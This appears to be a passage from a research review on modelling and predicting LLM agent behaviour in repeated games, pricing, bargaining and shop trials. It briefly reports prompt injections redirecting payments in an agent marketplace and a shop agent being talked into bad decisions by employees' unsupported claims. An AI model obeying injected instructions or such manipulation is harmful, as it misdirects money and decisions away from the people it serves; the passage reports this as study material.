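Laboratory games usually show every agent the history in one fixed format, while builders of real systems have to choose which parts of it to include. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested how much this choice matters. In a game taken from an earlier experiment with people, 18 copies of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) each chose a route to the same destination 40 times in a row.

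In the first version, 18 drivers choose between two routes, and a route with n drivers costs each of them 210 + 10n. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each driver's cost is 300. The second version adds a link between the two routes, which creates a third route. That route has the lowest cost for each driver whatever the others do, but if all 18 take it, each driver's cost is 360, so they all end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

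The researchers varied three features of the history. It was either the full conversation, including the agent's earlier answers, or a summary of each round. It included either the agent's payoffs or its regret, which here means how much more the best route would have earned in that round. It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the third route.

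| What the history shows | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The best-response predictor predicts the third route for every agent in every round, so for the same model in the same game it would be right 26 percent of the time with one format and 98 percent with another. People in the earlier experiment averaged 14.8, so the agents came closest to human play with one format (a summary with payoffs and the agent's own choices) and closest to equilibrium with a different one.

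In the version with two routes, agents that saw the full conversation often crowded onto the same road. On average, the quieter road carried only about 15 percent of them, compared with about 40 percent for agents that saw summaries and 50 percent in equilibrium. We would expect this crowding if every agent best responds to the previous round. Suppose 13 drivers took the lower road and paid 340 each, while 5 took the upper road and paid 260. Each of the 13 could have paid 270 by switching. If all 13 switch in the next round, 18 drivers share the upper road and each pays 390.

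Goodyear and colleagues suggest that seeing the full conversation made agents short-sighted. But the full conversation also included the agents' own earlier reasoning, so comparing it with summaries doesn't separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of a longer history. Summaries also moved play towards the one-round equilibrium in Bichler and colleagues' pricing experiment, which used a different model.

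### Which predictors these differences weaken

**Unknown payoffs** cause the most trouble for best response, which requires knowing what every available action would earn, and none for inertia, which doesn't use payoffs. Estimating one missing number, such as the value of a click, may not be enough, because the bidder may want something other than profit. When Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for each bidder also wanting a certain level of visibility, the gradient rule's median error in the last-tenth series test fell from 9.3 to 7.8 percent, and predictions improved for 68 percent of bidders. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the researcher has to know what the agent counts as a reward. A rule based on profit would have misjudged the agent in Anthropic's shop. Anthropic suspects that the agent's training to be helpful made it act more like a friend who wants to be nice.

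**More players** make tit-for-tat hard to apply, because there is no single opponent to copy, but they don't always make best response harder. Even with many competitors, a Bing advertiser needs only two curves to describe their combined effect, one for clicks and one for costs. This simplification works while the competitors behave much as they did in the last round, but fails if they all react to the same event, as the drivers did when they switched roads together.

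**Open-ended actions** make inertia harder to apply, because researchers have to decide what counts as repeating an action. In one negotiation in Project Deal, a seller asked $75 for a folding bike, the buyer offered $55, and the seller suggested $65, which the buyer accepted. Inertia predicts the seller's second move correctly if the action is defined as "propose a price", but not if it is defined as the price itself. Reinforcement learning and EWA also need a list of possible actions. Researchers can make one by sorting free text into categories, but the accuracy they report will then depend partly on the categories. A rule made for bargaining, such as splitting the difference, would have predicted the $65 exactly.

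Fictitious play assumes that an opponent's past moves are a guide to its next one, so changing opponents are a particular problem for it. In Project Deal, an agent could face a different partner for each item, with no record of how that partner bargained. In the shop, customers tired of pushing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Giving more weight to recent rounds doesn't always help. When Noti and Syrgkanis did this with the rule that responds to the whole record, without any penalty for changing the bid, its predictions got worse.

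**Messages between agents** can cause all three predictors to fail, because their only inputs are moves and payoffs. The prompt injections in Magentic Marketplace redirected payments without changing any price or product. In Anthropic's shop, an employee claimed without evidence that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a certain name for the manager agent. The shop agent accepted the claim, which a model of its past sales could not have predicted.

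Messages between agents can also make it misleading to treat them as separate decision-makers. In the second phase of the shop trial, Anthropic gave the shop agent and its manager their own channel, which they used to discuss business strategy. If agents coordinate in this way, a researcher who predicts each agent's moves from its own record may mistake a shared plan for separate reactions to payoffs.

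**Memory and tools** can change an agent's behaviour in ways that look like reinforcement learning. Once the shop agent could always see what it had paid for an item, it could avoid selling at a loss without first losing money on that item. Someone fitting a reinforcement model to its sales might wrongly attribute the improvement to earlier losses. The agent could also use its customer records and notes to respond to events from months before, which a predictor that uses only the last few rounds would miss.

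**Model updates** affect any rule whose parameters come from earlier play. The shop changed from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the second phase, and a learning rate estimated before the switch might not have applied afterwards. Project Deal shows that replacing the model can change results even when the owner, item and instructions stay the same. Strict inertia has no parameters to go out of date, so a single change of habit leads to only one wrong prediction. An outside observer could look for sudden changes in several of an agent's habits at once, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol stations, and refit the predictor when such changes appear.

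### The age of the models tested

Published fits can also become outdated after the experiment ends. The rules fitted to language models in rock-paper-scissors, the inspection game and the pricing experiment mostly describe models from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The routing study used a model from 2024.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. In Affonso's tests, cooperation almost disappeared between two generations of OpenAI's small models, while the high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, newer models with better tools and instructions started setting sensible prices for ordinary customers, but determined employees could still talk them into bad decisions.
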